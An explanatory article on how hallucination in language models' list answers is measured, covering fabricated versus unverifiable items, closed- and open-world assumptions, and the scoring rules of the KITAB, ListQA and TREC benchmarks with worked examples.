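# Measuring hallucination in lists produced by language models: telling fabricated items from real ones that cannot be checked

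## What can be wrong with an item in a list

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with a list, such as an author's novels, the papers on a topic, or the winners of a prize. A single list can contain correct answers, real things that do not answer the question, and things that have never existed. Invented entries are the best-known form of hallucination, though many researchers use the word for any false statement a model makes. To measure how often a model hallucinates in its lists, an evaluator has to decide what, if anything, is wrong with each entry, usually by comparing it with a stored set of correct answers that is incomplete.

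In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and at least one edition of The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a syndicated summer reading list of 15 titles. Only five were real books, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* and Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse* were among the real ones. The other ten entries attached invented titles to the names of real writers. The first entry, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025), was *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel credited to Isabel Allende. Another was *The Rainmakers*, credited to Percival Everett, with a plot summary about artificial rain in the American West. The Sun-Times had licensed the list from King Features, a unit of Hearst, and the writer, Marco Buscaglia, told NPR that he had produced it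 partly with AI. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books*, the reference librarian Eddie Kristan says patrons then asked his library for the invented titles.

### Scoring a list item by item

A single grade suits a question with a single answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The instructions to the grading model use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. "Malia" alone, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" and the claim that Obama has no children are all graded incorrect, so an omission, an addition and a flat denial are treated alike. This loses little information when most questions ask for one date, name or number. Applied to the reading list, however, the same scheme would give a list with one invented title the same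 grade as a list with ten.

Whole-list grades also depend heavily on length. Suppose each item a model gives is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A list of 10 items is then entirely right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and a list of 15 with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent, even though the model is equally reliable on each item.

Evaluators of longer prose had the same difficulty. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed *FActScore*, a method for scoring biographies written by language models. They found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and computed the share that a chosen source supports. In their example, one biography scores 66.7 percent and another 10 percent, while an all-or-nothing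 rule would give both zero.

Lists have the advantage that a reader or a program can check each entry separately, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) note in *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 questions with list answers. Common automatic measures don't make use of this. Exact match, which requires identical text, rejects a whole answer because one entry reads "NE Patriots" where the stored answer has "New England Patriots". ROUGE, which measures word overlap, gives one score for the whole response and does not locate the bad entry. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran observe that another language model, when given the whole list to judge, tends to accept it if most of its entries look plausible. That tendency would do the most damage with answers like the reading list, which has real authors and detailed blurbs.

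Checking items one at a time covers only what the model wrote. If forty books belong in a list and the model names only one of them, none of its items is wrong. Evaluators therefore report completeness alongside item errors. Completeness, which information retrieval researchers call recall, is the share of the correct answers on record that the model's list contains.

### Three questions about an item

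An item is one entry in a model's list, such as a book title or a citation. If a user asks for the novels that a certain author published in the 1990s, an evaluator can ask whether each listed book exists, whether that author wrote it, and whether it meets the other conditions in the question, such as the date range. Researchers call these conditions constraints.

These questions identify different errors. An item that does not exist is fabricated. An item that exists but is by someone else is misattributed. If the author did write the book, but in 1984, the attribution is correct, and the model either has the wrong date for the book or did not apply the condition. A user who asked for something to read would hardly mind the 1984 novel, but could spend an afternoon looking for a fabricated one.

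An evaluator must decide what identifies an item before judging whether it exists. The newspaper list credited Brit Bennett with a novel called *Hurricane Season*, about family tensions as a storm approaches. Bennett wrote no such book, but Book and Film Globe's *These Aren't the Books You're Looking For* points out that Fernanda Melchor wrote a real novel with that title. The entry is misattributed if the title alone identifies the book, but fabricated if the title, author and plot together identify it. Two careful evaluators could therefore count different numbers of fabrications in the same list.

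When a search for an item fails, the evaluator should label the item "unresolved", because the checks neither confirmed that it exists nor showed it to be fabricated. "Real but unverifiable" cannot be used as a label, since an evaluator who knew the item was real would have verified it. Work on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, makes the same distinction. *Start from Zero* (2024), a paper on filling gaps in these databases, sorts facts by whether they are true and whether the database contains information about them, which gives four categories: known-true, known-false, unknown-true and unknown-false. A real book that nobody can trace is unknown-true and an invented book that nobody has exposed is unknown-false, but the two cannot be told apart using the database alone.

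Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, says she cannot prove definitively that a reference does not exist (Roth 2026, *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*). She can report that it is missing from the place where a real article should appear. The strength of this evidence depends on the place. A novel by Isabel Allende would be in every large catalogue, so its absence from all of them is close to conclusive, but a single letter in an archive might appear in no catalogue. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia tells Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that her staff find it much harder to show that a unique record does not exist. Her library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email. In its *Important notice*, the International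 Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a heavily used archive, explains that when nobody can find a reference, the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made up the reference.

### Closed-world and open-world readings

Most evaluations of lists start by comparing the model's items with a reference list, the stored set of correct items, rather than with a search. An item has a match if the evaluator decides that it and a reference item are the same thing, even if they are worded differently. The results then depend on how the evaluator interprets an item without a match.

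*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the two standard ways database researchers interpret a missing statement. The closed-world assumption is that the database contains every true statement in its field, so a missing statement is false. Under the open-world assumption, the database may be incomplete, so the truth of a missing statement is unknown. The paper's example is a small database about Marie Curie that records her Polish citizenship and no other. Asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The closed-world answer is correct in this case, but the database also omits her French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and a closed-world system would wrongly deny both.

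Neither assumption works everywhere. The closed-world assumption is reasonable where somebody keeps complete records, as with a company's employees or the membership of major sports leagues, but it produces false denials where the records have gaps. The open-world assumption avoids false denials but never allows the answer "no", so an evaluator who held to it strictly could not call *Tidewater Dreams* an error. Razniewski and colleagues therefore discuss compromises that treat some parts of a database as closed and others as open. One of these, the partial completeness assumption, is that if a database lists at least one value for a given person and relation, it lists them all. For books, this means that a catalogue with one of an author's titles has all of them. An evaluator who counts each unmatched title as "not by this author" relies on that assumption, even if it is unstated. Razniewski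 and colleagues report that it works very well for attributes such as birthplace or gender, where each person has one value or a few. It is much riskier for bibliographies, which can run to a hundred titles in several languages.

The choice affects scores as well as individual verdicts. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, argue that treating every missing fact as false can make the metrics for knowledge-graph systems unfair and inconsistent. Min and colleagues ask whether Wikipedia supports a statement, and leave aside whether it is true everywhere. That makes the score well defined, but a statement still counts against the model if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. When they examined 30 unsupported statements from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI, 23.3 percent were errors that annotators could find only by reading a whole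 page, often because Wikipedia lacked something it should have contained if the statement were true. One such statement placed the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither the page on Faye nor the page on the film mentions the other. Scoring the statement as an error for that reason applies Marcyk's argument from the expected place.

### The KITAB benchmark

*KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023), a study led from Microsoft Research, shows how these choices work out at scale in a benchmark of list questions about books. The researchers drew 20,000 writers at random from Wikidata, the open database that supplies structured facts to Wikipedia. They removed writers born before 1850 and those with fewer than 10 or more than 300 works on their profiles, which left 1,505. They then looked these up by name and birth year in Open Library, an online book catalogue, and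 kept the 599 who had at least five works there after cleaning. They also chose 12 well-known authors by hand for quality checks, bringing the total to 611.

Abdin and colleagues took each author's reference list in KITAB from Open Library. They kept only titles in English, excluded books with more than two authors to remove most multi-author collections, and checked authorship against Wikidata because Open Library listed some books under people who did not write them. These filters make the lists more accurate but also remove some real books, so a model can name a real anthology with four authors that is missing from KITAB.

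Every question names an author and adds one or two constraints. A typical one asks for the books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Other constraints concern the first or last letter of the title, the number of words in it, or whether it contains the name of a person or a city. Of the 12,989 questions, 8,239 have one constraint and 4,750 have two. About 8 percent of the one-constraint questions have no correct answer in the data, so the right response is an empty list.

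Abdin and colleagues put the questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, then leading models, under three main conditions:

- In the no-context condition the model answers from memory.
- In the self-context condition the model first writes out all the author's books from memory and then selects those that meet the constraint.
- In the with-context condition the prompt supplies every book that KITAB records for the author, with dates, and the model selects from that list.

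The conditions differ in how well a closed-world reading fits them. The with-context prompt asks for books "in this list", so a title from outside it breaks the instruction even if the author really wrote it. Absence from the reference is an error by construction. When the model answers from memory, the question concerns all the author's books, and the reference is only a partial record of them. Abdin and colleagues match titles loosely, to allow for variant wordings, and label whatever remains unmatched "irrelevant", deliberately avoiding the word hallucination. (Min and colleagues use "irrelevant" differently, for statements that have nothing to do with the prompt.)

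One of their examples shows that the three questions about an item can have different answers. In the self-context condition, GPT-4 had to find books by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon with titles starting with "v". The reference data lists one, *Visual outline of Latin American history*. GPT-4 produced *Vatican and the Kremlin* and *Vatican in World Politics*, followed by four titles about the Catholic Church under European dictatorships. The first two meet the letter constraint. None of the six matches a book recorded for Fitzgibbon, and the comparison doesn't show whether any of them exists. A made-up title can meet a letter constraint, but it could not meet a date constraint, because a book that does not exist has no publication date.

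Developers still use KITAB to test newer models. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small reasoning models from Microsoft, gives precision and recall on KITAB with and without context. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, so it does not distinguish between kinds of incorrect items.

### A running example

An invented example illustrates each step of the scoring. A user asks a model for all the books a novelist published between 1990 and 1999. The reference list holds ten books by the novelist, four of which (W, X, Y and Z) were published in that period. The model returns ten strings, listed below with facts that an all-knowing observer would have.

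| Strings | What the model named | Exists? | By the novelist? | In the range? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Book X, in two spellings | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Book Y | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | Book Z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5, 6 | Books P and Q | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | Book R, by another writer | yes | no | does not matter | no |
| 8 | Book S, which the reference lacks | yes | yes | yes | no |
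| 9, 10 | Title T, invented, in two variants | no | no | no | no |

An evaluator with only the reference list sees only the last column. Strings 7 to 10 have no match, and the comparison cannot tell them apart. Under a closed-world reading, all four count as books the novelist did not write, which is right for R and T but wrong for S. Under an open-world reading, all four count as unknown, which is reasonable for S but leaves the invented title T unflagged. The model also left out W, which judging the ten strings cannot reveal. The ten strings name only eight different titles, because X and T each appear twice.

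## Matching items to a reference list and merging duplicates

Strings 1 and 2 in the running example are two spellings of the same book's title. An evaluator who required identical text would reject at least one of them, and one who counted every string would credit the model twice for one book. A scoring method therefore needs rules for deciding when two titles are the same and for handling repeats. Both rules affect the counts before anyone checks whether an unmatched title exists.

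### How KITAB matches titles

In early tests Abdin and colleagues found that models left out subtitles, varied the wording of titles and repeated them. They did not want such details to lower a model's score, so they made the matching as lenient as they could. It has four steps:

1. A program puts each title in lower case, strips the punctuation and removes a leading "The", "A" or "An".
2. It compares the model's title with every title recorded for the author, and accepts a match if either title contains the other.
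3. It also accepts a match if the two titles are at least 80 percent similar by Levenshtein distance, a measure based on the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other.
4. It groups all the model's strings that match the same reference book into one cluster. Each string without a match becomes a cluster of its own.

The comparison covers all the author's recorded books, including those that fail the constraint in the question. In the running example, P and Q therefore have matches even though the novelist published them outside the 1990s.

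The containment check in step 2 deals with subtitles. A model may write "Gödel, Escher, Bach" where the reference has "Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid", or the reverse. In one KITAB question, GPT-4 had to list Michael Scott's books with four-word titles. It returned five fantasy novels, each with the series subtitle attached, such as "alchemyst the secrets of the immortal nicholas flamel". The reference data has the short forms, such as *The Alchemyst*, but all five matched, so the scorer could correctly treat them as real books by Scott that broke the word-count constraint.

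### What 80 percent similarity means

For approximate matching, Abdin and colleagues cite SeatGeek's *FuzzyWuzzy*, a Python library that offers several similarity scores. They give their threshold but don't specify which score they used, and the choice can matter. In the library's examples, "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" and "wuzzy fuzzy was a bear" score 91 on the simple ratio but 100 on a ratio that ignores word order. In a search for "new york jets", "New York Giants", a different team, scores 78, just under KITAB's threshold. SeatGeek also warns that installing an optional package to speed up the library can change some results.

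The documentation of RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module* gives a common formula for the simple ratio:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (length of first string + length of second string)

Its example compares "lewenstein" (10 letters) with "levenshtein" (11 letters). Turning the first into the second takes one deletion and two insertions, because replacing "w" with "v" counts as a deletion and an insertion. The similarity is therefore 1 − 3/21, or about 86 percent. The plain Levenshtein distance counts a replacement as one edit, so the distance here is 2.

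The table below shows the formula's results for six pairs of cleaned titles. Dividing the plain Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer title would change the percentages but none of the decisions.

| First title | Second title | Similarity | Does one contain the other? | Match? | Same book? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| children of lir | childrenof lir | 97% | no | yes | yes |
| sulu (a misspelling) | sula | 75% | no | no | yes |
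| alchemyst the secrets of the immortal nicholas flamel | alchemyst | 29% | yes | yes | yes |
| alchemyst (with the series subtitle) | magician (with the same subtitle) | 88% | no | yes | no |
| one hundred years of solitude | 100 years of solitude | 72% | no | no | yes |
| beloved country | beloved | 64% | yes | yes | no |

A percentage threshold is strict for short titles and loose for long ones. An 80 percent threshold lets two titles of the same length differ in one letter out of five. That allows ten different letters in a title of fifty but none in a title of four, so one wrong letter in Toni Morrison's *Sula* prevents a match (1 − 2/8 = 75 percent). The full titles of *The Alchemyst* and *The Magician*, which are different novels, have 53 and 52 characters and differ by 13 insertions and deletions, so they count as a match (1 − 13/105 = 88 percent). KITAB avoids this particular error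 because its reference data has the short titles, but any series with a long shared subtitle carries the same risk.

The reference list can itself contain duplicates. Abdin and colleagues also used an 80 percent similarity threshold to merge repeated entries from Open Library. Their list for Gabriel García Márquez still has both "100 Years of Solitude" and "One hundred years of solitude", each dated 1967, because the numeral lowers the similarity to 72 percent and neither title contains the other. If a model asked for all his books names the novel once, under its usual title, the scorer matches one entry and counts the other as an omission, which lowers the model's completeness even though it left nothing out.

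### False matches

Suppose a model credits Toni Morrison with an invented novel called *Beloved Country*. A containment check would match it to her real novel *Beloved* because the invented title contains the real one. If the model also listed *Beloved*, the two titles would be merged and the fabricated one dropped as a duplicate. If it didn't, the model would get credit for a book it never named. The check would also match Alan Paton's *Cry, the Beloved Country* to *Beloved* if a model listed it as Morrison's, so the misattribution would be missed.

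Short titles cause most of the trouble because they are the most likely to occur inside other titles. Morrison also wrote the novel *Love*, whose title appears inside "Beloved". If the program compares characters rather than whole words, the correct answer "Beloved" matches two of her books. Abdin and colleagues do not state which title takes priority when a string matches several.

KITAB's data contains similar cases. The reference list for Russell Humke Fitzgibbon has nine titles, one of which is *Latin America*. Three others contain that phrase: *Assessing democracy in Latin America*, *A directory of Latin American political parties* and *Visual outline of Latin American history*. To compute completeness, the scorer checks each reference book for an approximate match in the model's answer. Taken literally, this rule would give four out of nine to a model that answered only "Latin America"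 when asked for all of Fitzgibbon's books.

The actual program may match titles more narrowly than the description suggests. Abdin and colleagues also used a containment check to remove duplicates from the reference lists, yet *Latin America* and *Assessing democracy in Latin America* are still separate entries. Their manual quality check does not settle the matter, because they searched the web for titles that the program had marked as not by the author. That search can find real books missing from the reference but not invented titles that the program wrongly matched, so the number of false matches in KITAB is unknown.

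### From strings to clusters

KITAB's procedure groups the ten strings of the running example into nine clusters. Strings 1 and 2 both match book X and form one cluster. Y, Z, P and Q have one cluster each. Strings 7 to 10 have no match, so each forms its own cluster. Also merging the two variants of the invented title T would leave eight.

KITAB never merges those variants, because it has no reference book to attach them to. (Abdin and colleagues describe the model's answer as a set of strings, so an exact repeat may drop out at the start, but a variant would not.) A model can therefore list a real book in three spellings without penalty, while three spellings of an invented book count as three unmatched titles. In the running example, four of the ten strings (40 percent) have no match. Merging only the matched repeats, which is meant to favour the model, raises the unmatched share to four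 of nine, or 44 percent. Merging all the repeats lowers it to three of eight, or 37.5 percent.

Merging unmatched strings by the same 80 percent rule would create a different error. GPT-4's unmatched titles for Fitzgibbon included "catholic church and the totalitarian regime in italy" and "catholic church and the authoritarian regime in austria". These are about 86 percent similar, so the rule would merge them, but a reader would count two books because they name different countries. Counting the separate titles a model invented requires a stricter rule for unmatched strings, or a person to read them.

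### One-to-one pairing in ListQA

In ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran instead match each reference item to at most one of the model's items, using a language model to decide whether the two mean the same thing. They prompt the model to write a numbered list, and each reference answer has 3 to 10 items.

A program first extracts the items by looking for a line break followed by a number, a full stop and a space. It gives no credit for information outside the list. In one example, a model listed three college basketball teams correctly but described how their seasons ended in a sentence after the list. The scorer treated this formatting mistake as a factual one and marked all three results incorrect.

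The program then compares every item from the model with every reference item, using ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. It pairs items so that the total overlap is as high as possible and each item appears in at most one pair. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, a standard method for this kind of assignment problem.

The Morrison example shows why the total matters. Suppose the reference list has *Beloved* and *Jazz*, and the model answers "Beloved Country" and then "Beloved". The invented title has an overlap of 0.67 with *Beloved*, the exact title has an overlap of 1, and neither shares a word with *Jazz*. A program that matched each item in order to the best reference item still available would pair the invented title with *Beloved*, leaving no match for the correct answer. The assignment method compares the two possible totals, 0.67 and 1, and chooses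 the higher one, which pairs the correct title with *Beloved*. "Beloved Country" is left unmatched and counts as incorrect, whereas KITAB would have merged it with the real book.

If the model names only "Beloved Country", the program pairs it with *Beloved*, because any overlap above zero is enough. The grader, an open-weight language model called GPT-OSS-120B, then has to reject the pair. It labels each pair correct or incorrect. It is instructed to accept "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", but to reject an answer that gives the right team and says the quarterback Tom Brady started there in 2002 instead of 2000, even though almost all the words match. Pairing the items first also saves computation. For two lists of ten items, grading every combination would take 100 gradings, but grading only the pairs takes at most ten.

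The instructions are less clear about additional details. In one example, the grader accepts "Malia Obama" with a birthday that the reference does not contain. In another, the grader rejects the right team and dates because the answer also gives numbers of Super Bowl wins, touchdowns and interceptions, which the grader cannot check against the reference. A correct item can therefore count as an error because of a detail that nobody has shown to be false.

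Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use the example of a question asking which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The reference list has four films. The model names three of them and adds *Wonderlus*, which was nominated in 2017 but did not win. Three of the model's four items are correct, so precision is 0.75, and it found three of the four winners, so recall is also 0.75. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran call *Wonderlus* a hallucination, although the film exists.

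### How well the automatic grading agrees with people

To validate the method, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade 3,313 items from 571 answers. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B) wrote the answers, which covered about 200 questions. The answers' automatic F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the F1 scores from the human grades. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The automatic scores were slightly lower than the human ones for all three models. For Claude Opus 4.7, for example, the automatic average was 0.346 and the human average was 0.374.

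Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also checked 3,313 pairings by hand and found 3,303 correct, or 99.7 percent. For two models, they replaced word overlap with a comparison of sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and the average scores changed by less than 0.002. They attribute the small difference to the lists containing short names, dates and titles, which models rarely paraphrase. The result may not hold for lists of longer items, such as full citations or descriptions of events.

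The language model and the human graders agreed less often on single items than the correlation might suggest. They gave the same label to 92.8 percent of items and different labels to about 240. A simple rule that accepted any pair with a word overlap of at least 0.5 agreed with the human graders on 89.3 percent. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average score, but they still matter to someone who wants to know which entries are wrong. The human graders also used the same criteria and reference answers as the language model, so their agreement shows that the model applies the reference as a person would, but not whether an unmatched item exists.

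### Distinct answers in the TREC evaluations

One-to-one pairing penalizes repeats. Book X can pair with only one of strings 1 and 2, so the other counts as incorrect, just like an invented title. In the running example, three of the ten strings would count as correct, for a precision of 0.30. The model listed three of the four books from the 1990s, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.43.

Evaluators penalised repeated items long before chatbots. The question-answering track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested systems that searched a collection of documents for answers. The track introduced list questions in 2001. Voorhees (2002) explains in *Overview of the TREC 2001 Question Answering Track* that systems had to distinguish among instances they found in different documents. For one question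 in 2004, systems had to list the books Franz Kafka wrote.

The scoring rule appears in Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. A human assessor read a system's whole list and judged each answer. If several correct answers were equivalent, the assessor marked an arbitrary one of them as distinct and left the others unmarked. The scores were:

- precision = correct, distinct answers / all answers returned
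- recall = correct, distinct answers / all known answers

A repeated answer adds to the number of answers returned but not to the number of distinct answers, so it lowers precision. The 2004 evaluation used this rule for 55 list questions with an average of 8.8 known answers each. Voorhees and Dang report the same rule in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* for 93 questions with an average of 12.5 known answers each.

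The table compares how the three methods treat the repeats in the running example. For all three, only X, Y and Z count as correct, so that the results are comparable.

| Method | What it counts | Second spelling of X | Second variant of T | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB | 9 clusters | merged at no cost | another unmatched title | 3/9 (33%) |
| KITAB with variants of T merged | 8 clusters | merged at no cost | merged at no cost | 3/8 (37.5%) |
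| ListQA | 10 items | incorrect | incorrect | 3/10 (30%) |
| TREC | 10 answers | correct but not distinct | incorrect | 3/10 (30%) |

TREC and ListQA give the same precision, but TREC's labels keep more information. They show that the second spelling of X repeats a correct answer, while ListQA marks it incorrect, just like the invented title. Using ListQA's incorrect items to count hallucinations would therefore include that repeat.

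TREC also handled items missing from the reference differently. Systems had to support each answer with a document from the collection. The list of known answers combined those the assessor had found while preparing the question with all the correct answers that any system returned. Book S, which the reference in the running example lacks, would therefore count as correct if a system supplied a supporting document, and precision would then be 4/10.

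Human assessors were not perfectly consistent either. In 2004, 15 pairs of submissions contained identical answers to the list questions, and the assessors judged each submission separately. The average F scores matched in seven pairs and differed by at most 0.006 in the rest, but in one pair the assessors scored seven individual questions differently. Voorhees left these differences in the results as a measure of the error in the judging.

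## Labelling items as satisfied, unsatisfied or irrelevant

After grouping a model's titles into clusters, KITAB's program gives each cluster one of three labels. A cluster is irrelevant if it matches none of the author's recorded books. A cluster that matches one is satisfied if it also meets the remaining constraint, such as a date range or a first letter, and unsatisfied if it doesn't. The constraint doesn't affect the label of an irrelevant cluster, so GPT-4 got no credit for "Vatican and the Kremlin" even though it starts with the right letter.

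### The fractions, completeness and "all correct"

For each question, Abdin and colleagues divide the number of clusters with each label by the number of all clusters:

- satisfied fraction = satisfied clusters / all clusters
- unsatisfied fraction = unsatisfied clusters / all clusters
- irrelevant fraction = irrelevant clusters / all clusters

Every cluster has exactly one label, so the three fractions add up to 1. The running example has nine clusters. X, Y and Z are satisfied, so the satisfied fraction is 3/9 (33 percent). P and Q are by the novelist but from outside the 1990s, so the unsatisfied fraction is 2/9 (22 percent). R, S and the two variants of T have no match, so the irrelevant fraction is 4/9 (44 percent).

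To measure completeness, the program starts from the reference list instead. It looks for an approximate match in the model's answer for each recorded book that meets the constraint. The model in the running example named three of the four such books and left out W, so completeness is 3/4. An answer is "all correct" only if the satisfied fraction and completeness both equal 1.

Abdin and colleagues calculate these scores for each question and then average them. An answer with two titles therefore counts as much as one with twenty, and an average irrelevant fraction of 0.26 doesn't mean that 26 percent of all the titles were irrelevant. Their definitions also don't cover empty answers, where the number of clusters to divide by is zero, even though an empty list is the right response to some questions.

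### What each score misses

The table shows scores for other possible answers to the question in the running example. The reference list has ten books by the novelist, four of them (W, X, Y and Z) from the 1990s.

| Answer | Satisfied | Unsatisfied | Irrelevant | Completeness | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten strings of the running example | 3/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/4 | no |
| Y alone | 1/1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | no |
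| All ten recorded books | 4/10 | 6/10 | 0 | 4/4 | no |
| All ten recorded books and 30 invented titles | 4/40 | 6/40 | 30/40 | 4/4 | no |
| W, X, Y and Z | 4/4 | 0 | 0 | 4/4 | yes |
| W, X, Y, Z and S | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/4 | no |

A model that names only one book, correctly, has a perfect satisfied fraction, although it leaves out three of the four recorded answers. It can also reach full completeness by listing many titles, even if most of them are invented.

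The irrelevant fraction can also mislead when read alone. It is zero for the answer with all ten recorded books, even though six are from the wrong decade. Extra wrong answers can improve it. If the model in the running example had added the other four recorded books from outside the 1990s, its irrelevant fraction would have fallen from 4/9 (44 percent) to 4/13 (31 percent), although the same four unmatched titles would still be in the list.

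Padding a list or keeping it very short doesn't help a model score "all correct", but that measure treats one omission the same as thirty inventions. It also depends on the reference list being complete. S is a real 1990s book by the novelist, but the reference list omits it, so the fullest correct answer in the table fails and the answer without S passes.

### How the program checks a constraint

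A program needs only the title to check its first letter, last letter and number of words. To check dates and names, it needs information stored with the reference books, and errors in that information lead to wrong labels.

To find human names in titles, Abdin and colleagues used Azure Cognitive Services, a set of Microsoft language tools, and GPT-4, because both were good at recognising names from different cultures. GPT-4 therefore helped produce some of the labels used to test it. For city names, they combined the Azure tools with Geonames, a database of places with more than 1,000 inhabitants. Some of those places share their names with ordinary words, as the English town of Reading does, so a title may be labelled as containing a city where a reader would see only the ordinary word.

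Publication date is the most common constraint, appearing in 3,043 of the 8,239 questions with one constraint. When Open Library has several entries for a book, Abdin and colleagues keep the earliest year, which works only if the catalogue has an early edition. KITAB dates Gabriel García Márquez's *The Autumn of the Patriarch* to 2008, but it came out in 1975. It dates Johnston McCulley's *Captain Fly-by-Night* to 2012, more than fifty years after he died. If a model correctly lists *The Autumn of the Patriarch* among García Márquez's books of the 1970s, the novel is labelled unsatisfied. In the with-context condition, the wrong date appears in the prompt, and a model that follows it is marked correct. Such errors lower the scores for answers from memory and make the supplied list look more helpful than it is.

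For word counts, the program accepts titles with one word more or fewer than the question asks for. Abdin and colleagues added this tolerance to help the models, but it can also lower their completeness scores. When GPT-4 had to list Michael Scott's books with four-word titles, the reference list had 17 correct answers. Only six of these have four words as spelled in the data, while nine have three and two have five. A model that listed only those six would have a satisfied fraction of 1 but a completeness of 6/17, or 0.35, if the program computes completeness from that list. The tolerance may partly explain why GPT-4's completeness on word-count questions was 0.39, and only 2 percent of its answers were all correct, even with all the author's books in the prompt.

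A cluster of several strings is satisfied if any one of them meets the constraint. Suppose a question asks for titles ending in "h", and a model gives both "Gödel, Escher, Bach" and the full title, which ends in "Braid". The cluster is satisfied because the short title ends in "h". If the model gives only the full title, the cluster is unsatisfied. Taken literally, however, the rules still count the book as found when the program computes completeness, because that check requires only a matching title. An answer could then have a satisfied fraction of 0 and a completeness of 1.

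### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Abdin and colleagues tested models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but their results show how the scores relate to one another. The table gives the averages for questions with one constraint. Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Model and condition | Irrelevant | Satisfied | Unsatisfied | Completeness | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
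| GPT-4, no context | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, self-context | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, with context | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5, no context | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5, self-context | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

When GPT-4 answered from memory, about half of the titles in an average answer were correct, and the rest were split almost evenly between irrelevant titles and books that broke the constraint. It found about a quarter of the correct books on record. GPT-3.5, also answering from memory, had a lower irrelevant fraction but did worse on every other measure. Treating the irrelevant fraction as a hallucination rate would therefore make GPT-3.5 look more reliable than GPT-4.

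Self-context, in which a model selects from its own list of the author's books, raised the irrelevant fraction for both models. The fraction in the initial lists was 0.42 for GPT-4 and 0.47 for GPT-3.5, and selection reduced it to only 0.33 and 0.44. Abdin and colleagues conclude that the models could not recover from the wrong titles already in their lists. They also noticed that the models sometimes included titles in the first list that would meet the later constraint, as GPT-4 did with its two "Vatican" titles.

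### What the with-context condition isolates

When a model answers from memory, it may list a book from the wrong decade because it has the date wrong or because it fails to apply the date range. The with-context condition separates these causes by putting the books and their dates in the prompt. The model then doesn't need to recall anything about the author, so the remaining errors are mistakes in selecting from the list.

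Irrelevant titles almost disappeared in this condition, but on average 21 percent of the titles in GPT-4's answer still broke the constraint, and it missed 30 percent of the correct books even though they were in the prompt. In one question, it had to pick García Márquez's titles ending in "a" from a list of 31. The correct answers were *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*, but GPT-4 chose *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*. That answer has an irrelevant fraction of 0, an unsatisfied fraction of 1 and a completeness of 0.

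Abdin and colleagues also varied the maximum answer length by condition, allowing 400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without context, 1,000 with context and 3,000 for self-context. The prompts asked for a reason of one or two sentences before each title. If a reason and a title take about 40 tokens, a model without context reaches the limit after about ten books. The limit probably had little effect on the average, however, because GPT-4's completeness was only 0.26 in the self-context condition, where the limit was much higher.

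### First letters and last letters

The type of constraint affects which errors a model makes. GPT-4 did much better on questions about a title's first letter than on questions about its last.

| Constraint and condition | Irrelevant | Satisfied | Unsatisfied | Completeness | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, no context | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| First letter, with context | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
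| Last letter, no context | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Last letter, with context | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

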